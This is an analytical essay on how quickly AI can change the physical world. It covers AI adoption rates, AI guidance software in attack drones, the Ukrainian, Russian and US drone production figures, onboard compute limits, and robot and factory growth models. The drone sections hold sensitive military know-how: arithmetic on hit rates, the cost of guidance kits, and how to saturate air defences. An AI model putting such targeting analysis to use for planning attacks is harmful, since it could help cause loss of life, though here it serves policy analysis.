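Skeptics question the evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. But most people used AI rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, productivity across the whole economy would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%.

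The opposing view is that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can help install itself. A motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old files and draft new instructions for the staff. Claude agents translated most of Bun in 11 days, which shows how quickly old software can stop being an obstacle. OpenAI says an employee in its finance department with no coding background used an agent to build an advertising planning tool. In the past, the department would probably have had to wait for a programmer.

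People are also giving agents bigger jobs. OpenAI estimates that between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users of Codex, its programming agent, who requested at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost nothing to over 25%. The figures don't show how many jobs the agents finished, and most Codex users probably had some technical skill already. But the change took five months, whereas American factories took decades to get from the first electric motor to unit drive. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled.

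AI has reached individuals faster than computers did and far faster than electricity reached factories. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that counting users exaggerates the effect, and the office workers' unchanged meetings and the unused potential in bookkeeping both fit their account. Bick and colleagues' estimate of working hours, however, is from 2024, before agents could do long tasks. The heaviest users have since pulled far ahead of typical users, so some firms can be moving very fast even if the average is slow.

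Agents can remove the delays that come from missing software or expertise, but they can't give themselves access to secret data, accept legal responsibility for a diagnosis or persuade a general to share authority. People still have to make these decisions, though they could make them faster. A hospital that has approved one model, for example, may need less time to approve the next.

An AI developer faces the fewest of these delays when it uses its own model for research. Its staff can start before the public release and already know how to work with earlier versions, and the company can approve the use itself. The developer may therefore benefit from a better model within four months, even if a hospital or an army would spend most of that time getting permission to use it.

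## AI software in drones and other weapons

A factory has to build every attack drone, and a drone that works as intended destroys itself. Its guidance software costs almost nothing to copy, so an army can install a better version on 10,000 drones almost as easily as on one. Better software can make each drone more likely to hit its target, but it doesn't give the army more drones.

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 20% of them hit their targets, which gives 2,000 hits. New software raises the hit rate to 60% and the total to 6,000. With the old software, the army would have needed 30,000 drones to do as well, so the software is worth as much as 20,000 extra drones. In symbols, if N drones have a hit rate of p, then

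hits = N × p

Software that raises the hit rate from p to p′ multiplies the number of hits by p′/p. Since no hit rate can exceed 100%, the hits can increase by at most a factor of 1/p, which is five in this case. If each new version of the software halves the number of misses, the gains soon become small.

| Software | Hit rate | Hits from 10,000 drones | Added by this version |
|---|---|---|---|
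| Original | 20% | 2,000 | |
| Version 2 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Version 3 | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Version 4 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Version 5 | 95% | 9,500 | 500 |

An army that has used up its drones gains nothing from any of these versions of the software. The same software is also more useful to the side with more drones. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 60% adds 4,000 hits for an army with 10,000 drones and 40,000 for an army with 100,000.

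### Millions of small drones

Drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes in the Russia-Ukraine war, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera.

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In the same month, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gave an expected total of 6 to 7 million FPV drones for the year. By November, the estimate in *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (РБК-Україна) was 8 to 9 million. According to that article, the number of drones changed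 Russian assaults, which used to involve groups of 30 to 50 people.

Ukraine makes far fewer of the larger drones that can reach deep inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts output at about 300 a day, or 110,000 a year.

*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that Russia also builds many millions of FPV drones a year. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year in the hope of exhausting Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). That purpose suggests the drones ordered are long-range types. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in January that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників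 на добу*).

Ukrainian officials supplied nearly all of these figures, including the ones about Russia. Ukraine is asking its allies to pay for more drones, so its government has a reason to emphasize its own capacity and the Russian threat. Purchases have certainly grown. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry received about 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. But the ministry also had more foreign money to spend, so its purchases may have grown faster than production.

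### What a guidance module adds

An enemy can stop an ordinary FPV drone by jamming its radio link, which cuts off the pilot's video and control. A guidance module is a small computer that can take over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target while the video is still clear, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails.

The best-known claim about the effect on hit rates comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar's report for the Washington think tank CSIS, says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but going from 10% to even 70% would be a sevenfold improvement. Once the rate is 80%,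 better software can raise it by at most another quarter, to 100%.

The 70–80% figure may be generous. According to the report, Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a reasonable distance of the target rather than at an exact point on it. Units may also save the modules for their best pilots or easiest targets, in which case the software isn't the only cause of the difference.

A rough estimate of the hit rate for the whole fleet is much lower. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets that month. At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine makes about 830,000 a month, so it hit roughly one target for every four drones it built. Some of those drones only carry cameras, some attack more than once, and many were probably still in storage. But if the estimate is even roughly right, most Ukrainian drones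 fall far below 80%, and better guidance could still increase the number of hits several times over.

The software is free to copy, but each module also needs a computer and a camera. Let c be the price of a drone and m the price of the module. The module lowers the cost per hit only if

(c + m) / p′ < c / p

which means that m must be less than c × (p′/p − 1). If the module raises the hit rate from 20% to 60%, it is worth up to twice the price of the drone.

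FPV drones cost a few hundred dollars, and long-range Ukrainian drones cost up to about $30,000. In July 2025, the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. The table applies that price to both kinds of drone, with the same assumed hit rates.

| Drone | Price | Cost per hit without the kit (20%) | Cost per hit with the kit (60%) |
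|---|---|---|---|
| Small FPV | $500 | $2,500 | $3,333 |
| Long-range | $30,000 | $150,000 | $52,500 |

The kit cuts the long-range drone's cost per hit by almost two-thirds but raises the FPV drone's. A $200 module would more than halve the FPV drone's cost per hit. An army might buy the expensive kit anyway, because it also saves warheads and pilots' time, which can be harder to get than money.

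### Motors, batteries and explosives

American manufacturers are short of sensors, electric motors, batteries, computer chips, navigation systems and motor speed controllers, according to Roblin. The world has plenty of these parts, but the cheap ones come from China, and US law bars the American military from using them. Ukraine and Russia both build their FPV drones from mass-produced Chinese components. Motors are especially hard to replace because they contain strong permanent magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets.

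China could therefore slow drone production in either country by restricting exports, however good the guidance software was.

Larger drones have other bottlenecks. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply enough material for 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones, a long-range Iranian design, by 78% by 2029. Those figures imply a starting output of about 36,000 drones a year, well below the order for more than 100,000. The order may include decoys or other models, or the documents may use an old baseline.

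Every attack drone also needs a warhead. In June 2026, the Pentagon published a list of preferred munitions for its one-way attack drones. The list includes the large arms company Northrop Grumman and several start-ups, which are competing to supply cheap explosives that fit any drone (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*).

The number of armed drones an army can field is limited by its scarcest component. An army with 10,000 airframes and 6,000 warheads can arm 6,000 drones, so it would get at most 6,000 hits even if its software never missed.

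### Why the best model stays on the ground

The most capable AI models are far too large to run on a small drone. A server with eight B200 chips can hold Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights, but the server weighs well over 100 kilograms and draws more than 10 kilowatts.

*VLA-AN* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes small drones that follow written instructions, such as flying to the right-hand side of a particular chair. Their onboard computer added about 80 grams, ran at 30 watts and had 16 gigabytes of memory, about a thirtieth of what Kimi's weights need. Nvidia sells a more powerful computer for robots, but Wu and colleagues rejected it because extra weight shortens a drone's flight. Nearly all the electricity an onboard computer uses also turns into heat, which a small airframe has to get rid of.

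The models that fitted had 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite much of the software that ran them, which cut the time per decision from 4.1 seconds to about half a second. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in half a second.

Larger models can be much slower on limited hardware. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion parameters took 2.3 seconds to answer a question about a drone's view, while one with 11 billion took 31 seconds. At 72 kilometres an hour, the drone would fly 620 metres before the larger model answered. The smaller model's weights were heavily compressed and the larger model's were not, so size explains only part of the gap. But compression has its own risks in flight. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots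 in Complex Environments* (2026) describes stable control under heavy compression as an unsolved problem.

The drone could instead send its pictures to a data centre that can run a better model. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a model with only 256 million parameters, which answered questions about pictures of bridges and power lines. In the split arrangement, the drone's computer processed the picture and a remote server wrote the answer.

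| Where the model ran | Time with a poor connection | Time with a good connection |
|---|---|---|
| On the drone's computer | 2.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| On a remote server | 3.9 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Split between the two | 3.6 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The poor connection averaged 2.1 megabits a second and sometimes dropped to zero, even without jamming. In a war, an enemy can jam the link for the whole attack, leaving the drone with only its onboard model. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, but the cable adds weight and limits their range.

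A lead in frontier models therefore matters less in a small drone than in a data centre. The leader can still use its best model to write guidance software or to train a smaller model, but small models trained this way lose much of the larger model's ability on hard tasks. Ukraine instead retrained publicly available models on its own combat data and installed them on many kinds of drone, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Anyone could use the original models, so any advantage Ukraine had came from its combat data.

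That data can also be shared without being used up. Powers mentions an agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's battlefield data for developing swarms of AI drones. Russia has combat data too, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes its efforts to develop military AI.

### Targets and deliveries

The Pentagon has repeatedly had trouble getting the drones it orders. In August 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Press reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds.

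Its larger successor, the Drone Dominance Program, aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the winners receive orders. After the first trial, in early 2026, eleven companies were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The Pentagon had accepted its first batch by mid-June (Edwards 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By 25 August, more than five months after the trial, the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, according to Roblin's count. Only three companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection.

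At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine builds 13,440 in about half a day and 200,000 in a little over a week.

The drones in the second trial were much better. All 11 drone models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first trial had managed 10 kilometres, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Any gain from better batteries, motors or airframes won't reach the drones it already owns.

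Totals for "drones" can also mislead because some include systems for stopping drones. The Pentagon announced in November that it had delivered more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and only about 1,300 were attack drones (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). The first American squadron of one-way attack drones had deployed to the region in December 2025 (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026).

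| US programme | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand systems by August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline |
| Drone Dominance, first order | 22,320 drones within four and a half months | 13,440 after more than five months |
| Drone Dominance, all orders | More than 200,000 drones by 2027 | About 60,000 more planned after the second trial |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Thousands eventually | First two prototypes flew in 2025 |

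The uncrewed combat aircraft in the last row would fly alongside fighters such as the F-35. These drones cost millions of dollars each, so buying them involves much the same trade-off as buying Tigers.

China doesn't publish comparable targets or deliveries. It showed several types of uncrewed combat aircraft at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade is poor evidence of how many it has. Its factories are a better guide to what it could build, since they already supply parts for millions of Ukrainian and Russian drones a year. In a war of its own, China could keep those parts for itself.

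### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who developed adoption-capacity theory, calls large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass". Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) argue in *Stealth and Scale* that such weapons weaken the old trade-off between quality and quantity.

In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. From the 1970s, the United States developed much more accurate weapons, but they were so expensive that it accepted smaller forces. Horowitz and Schwartz think commercial satellites, better manufacturing and AI have since made accurate weapons cheap. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East show a definite change in the character of warfare.

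The 1/p limit helps explain why software would narrow the gap between cheap and expensive weapons. A missile that already hits 90% of the time can gain at most 11% from better guidance, while a cheap drone that hits 20% of the time can become up to five times as effective. In the tank example's terms, software raises a drone's worth, q, but not its unit cost, c, if the drone already carries a suitable computer.

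Cheap weapons can also be good value without being very accurate. Horowitz and Schwartz say that Russia can afford to use Shaheds even if only 10% or 20% get through. A Shahed costs between $10,000 and $50,000, so at the highest price and the lowest success rate, each hit costs $500,000. An advanced American air-launched missile can cost $2 million, so each hit can cost that much even if every missile hits. But the missile carries a much larger warhead, so one Shahed hit won't always have the same effect.

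In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz expect cheap drones to overwhelm an enemy's defences while expensive submarines and stealth aircraft, which are hard to find, attack the main target. If they are right, a military still has to divide its budget between cheap and expensive weapons, though the cheap ones can do more than before.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that Western countries put too much faith in uncrewed systems and too little in large numbers of soldiers, and that wars between machines would be neither cheaper nor more precise. Ukraine's millions of drones have not ended the fighting, which supports part of this argument. However, the argument is mainly about how wars begin and end, and a weapon can become cheaper per hit without making the whole war cheaper.

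### When the enemy adapts

The hit rate also depends on the enemy. Ukraine's FP-1, a long-range attack drone, may be recovering some of its effectiveness after what Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* calls "a long and steep decline". Russian guided bombs became more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit improved satellite navigation, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). *Drones and the Changing Character of War* compares such contests to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which both sides have to keep running just to stay in place. A countermeasure that works against one drone can also work against every other drone that runs the same software.

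Shooting drones down limits how many hits guidance software can achieve. According to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), Ukraine now shoots down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones. At that rate, only 4,500 of 10,000 drones would arrive, so even perfect aim could give no more than 4,500 hits. To get as many through as it would against no defence, Russia would need 2.2 times as many drones. Zelensky says that Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

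Large numbers of drones have another advantage when defenders can stop only a limited number at once. For example, defenders might be able to shoot down only 80 in a night, without being able to tell which ones would have missed.

| Drones launched | Drones that get through | Hits at 20% | Hits at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| 140 | 60 | 12 | 36 |
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 72 |

Doubling the attack from 100 drones to 200 gives six times as many hits, while tripling the hit rate gives three times as many. An attacker with 100 drones and the old software could match the tripled hit rate by launching 40 more. If there were no defences, the attacker would need 200 more. This makes Russia's strategy of exhausting air defences easier to understand. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies a similar subtraction to drone warfare, taken from the naval analyst Wayne Hughes's equations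 for missile exchanges.

Cheap interceptors can raise the defenders' limit. Horowitz and Schwartz warned in 2024 that shooting down cheap drones with million-dollar missiles was a losing proposition. Ukraine now also uses interceptor drones that cost under $2,000 each, according to the foundation that pays for some of them. Even if stopping one Shahed takes five interceptors, the defenders spend less than $10,000, the lowest estimate of the Shahed's price. Better guidance software helps these interceptors too, so it doesn't necessarily favour the attacker.

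Submarines and stealth aircraft can avoid much of this contest if the enemy can't find them, but they remain expensive and few. The United States can install better software on every submarine it has, but building another one still takes years.

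## Robots and the speed of factory expansion

A better AI model might help its owner get around physical limits by designing factories and controlling the robots that build them. But machines multiply far more slowly than files. If each rack of chips that holds a model copies it to another rack every 40 seconds, one copy becomes 1,024 in under seven minutes. A stock of machines that doubles every year takes ten years to grow by the same factor.

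The world's stock of factory robots is growing even more slowly. About 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the stock doubles in about eight years and grows a thousandfold in about 80.

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, and the United States almost 38,500. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, up from 30% in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics expects 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, about a third more than in 2025.

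Humanoid robots are a tiny part of the robot industry so far. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. This growth may not continue, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, as the robots can't yet do much useful work.

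Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. The G1, a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $13,500. Tesla's reported target price for its full-size Optimus is $20,000. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. This assumes the robot can do the job as fast as a person. At a quarter of that speed, it would take 24 weeks.

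### What the software can do

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It had tested the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026).

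凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google didn't disclose the number of trials, their length or the line speed. It is also unclear what counted as a success. If the 96% applies to a single bracket and a container needs ten, the robot fills about two in three containers without a mistake.

智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new version had a success rate of 93% at closing a toolbox and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0% on both tasks for its predecessor.

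General-purpose language models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

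Progress in robotics has been fast. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks five sets of tests in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). In August 2025, the best system succeeded at least four times in five on 17% of the tasks. That share rose to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Language models now rank first and second on Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. This somewhat supports Binder's view that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If that is right, a country that leads in general AI models will probably lead in robot control too.

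### Copying a skill to other robots

Artificial Analysis' experiment also shows how robots can share what they learn. Each model practised a task five times and wrote notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each time starting from a copy of those files. The owner of 10,000 identical robots could have one practise and then copy its notes and code to the rest.

Copying is harder between robots with different bodies, because a movement that works for a five-fingered hand doesn't work for a two-fingered gripper. Developers therefore train one model on data from many kinds of robot, as Google DeepMind (2025) did for an earlier version of Gemini Robotics. Version 2.5 can control both Apollo 2's five-fingered hands and the two-fingered grippers of the Franka Duo robot.

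A model that runs on both bodies may work better on one than the other. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the version released in July 2026.

| Body | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered grippers | General picking and placing | 74% |
| Two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 90% |
| Five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
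| Five-fingered hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Five-fingered hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |

The tasks differ, so the hands aren't the only reason for the lower scores. According to The Robot Report, a smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. An owner with 50 robot designs would have to collect that data 50 times, however many robots of each design it had. That would be little work, provided a few hours of data are enough for the robots to work reliably.

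Software can't remove every difference between robots. Many of the 5 million robots already in factories are arms that repeat programmed movements, and without cameras they can't use a vision model.

### Machines that build machines

The argument for an "industrial explosion" is that AI could make physical production grow much faster than it ever has. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases. In the first, AI directs people, who do the manual work. In the second, robots replace them and build more robots and factories. The third depends on atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom.

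A country today can't grow quickly just by building factories, because it would have no one to work in them. If factories could also produce their own workers, it could put most of its output into further growth. Let y be what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year after paying for materials, s the share of this that goes into new machines, and d the share of machines that wear out. Then

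growth rate = sy − d

With made-up values of 1.1 for y and 0.1 for d, the economy doubles in a year if it reinvests everything. It grows 45% if it reinvests half and 12% if it reinvests a fifth.

Binder makes a far more detailed calculation from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. These tables include steel, electricity, machine tools and buildings, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's imaginary chip economy left out everything a chip factory needs except chips. Binder adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

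| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, at the 2025 rate | 8 years | 80 years |
| Binder's automated economy, reinvesting as much as possible | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| The same economy, reinvesting half | 20 months | 17 years |
| The same economy, without fossil fuels | Nearly 2 years | Nearly 20 years |
| Copies of a model, each rack sending to another | 40 seconds | Under 7 minutes |

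Binder assumes no new technology, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the result. But Binder does assume AI that can do any work people can do, and says current systems aren't close to that.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for a doubling time of one week. If a million robots doubled in number every week, there would be a trillion after 20 weeks, more than 100 for every person on Earth. Growth at that rate would therefore soon run into natural limits.

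Yearly doubling wouldn't begin immediately either. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Machine tools are scarce at first, and investors outbid other buyers for them. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

### Gearboxes, power plants and permits

Denain and Rivière look at what manufacturers would need to build robots on that scale. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid in their estimate needs six reducers of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million a year. That is enough for

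3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

if no other industry uses any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. On the other hand, reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly.

The time needed to build factories is another constraint. A new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Finding enough people shouldn't be difficult. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

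Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people still run the factories. At 10 million a year, building a billion would take a century, so output would have to keep growing long after 2030 for robots to replace most manual workers.

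Wars show that production of one item can grow faster than the whole economy. American tank output multiplied by 2.6 a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War and by 4.5 a year afterward. The United States achieved this partly by converting car factories, but an economy can't double its total output by moving resources from one industry to another.

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in an AI developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result, because bigger expansions depend on slower kinds of construction.

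| What the developer needs | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as on the earlier trend. The estimate is rough. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the delay at eight months for each tenfold increase and says it could be only four. Lead times can also shrink when a company is in a hurry. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while most projects of that size take one to two years.

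A simple calculation shows how such delays would affect an economy that could otherwise double every year. Suppose that every new machine starts work L years after its owner orders it. The machines that start work today reflect the orders of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e<sup>gL</sup>. If g<sub>0</sub> is the growth rate without delays, the actual rate g must satisfy

g = g<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−gL</sup>

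| Delay before new machines start work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 7.5 months, as for a fast Chinese factory | 1.4 years |
| 2 years, as for a fast Western factory | 2 years |
| 4.5 years, as for a new chip factory | 2.9 years |

Long delays slow the growth a great deal but don't stop it. Binder's own estimate with construction delays is well under two years, because installing some equipment takes much less time than building a chip factory.

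Environmental reviews of large American projects took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. If every project needed one, the delay would be as damaging as the case in the last row of the table. Binder replies that strict rules would mostly move the growth elsewhere, because the profits would be enormous and if one state or country banned the robots, another would allow them. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. This is a good argument that regulation wouldn't stop growth everywhere, but a country with slow permits would still grow more slowly.

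Binder expects mining to matter little because it accounts for only about 1% of output, so minerals could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. This argument doesn't account for the time it takes to open a mine. Like other weak links, mining can delay everything else despite its small share of spending. Oil is the one resource Binder expects to run short, and an economy could replace it with electricity, though it would grow more slowly.

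Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. By then AI might be able to do the last task too. Amdahl's law gives the same limit of 20 when AI speeds up 95% of a job, but twentyfold growth would still transform the economy.

### Better models or more factories

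Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the production. A four-month head start, which is about how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, gives only 26% more.

China's lead in factories is much larger than that. In 2025, China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. If both countries could double their installations every year, the United States would have to start doubling more than three years before China to catch up. Allies would help, but the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about 130,000 robots in 2025, little more than a third of China's total.

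A country can also lose its head start if it builds factories slowly. Suppose two countries have equally large industries, and the one with the better model begins automating two years before the other. If the leader's factories take two years to build and the follower's take seven and a half months, the leader's economy doubles every 2 years and the follower's every 1.4 years, as in the table above. The follower overtakes the leader a little over six years after the leader began. The leader could delay this by converting old car plants, which takes only slightly longer than building a new factory in China.

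A country with many factories and a weaker model has an easier problem, because it can load a better model in minutes once it gets one. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. But it would need chips as well as robots, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Its robots would also be of little use for jobs that only the leading country's model could do.
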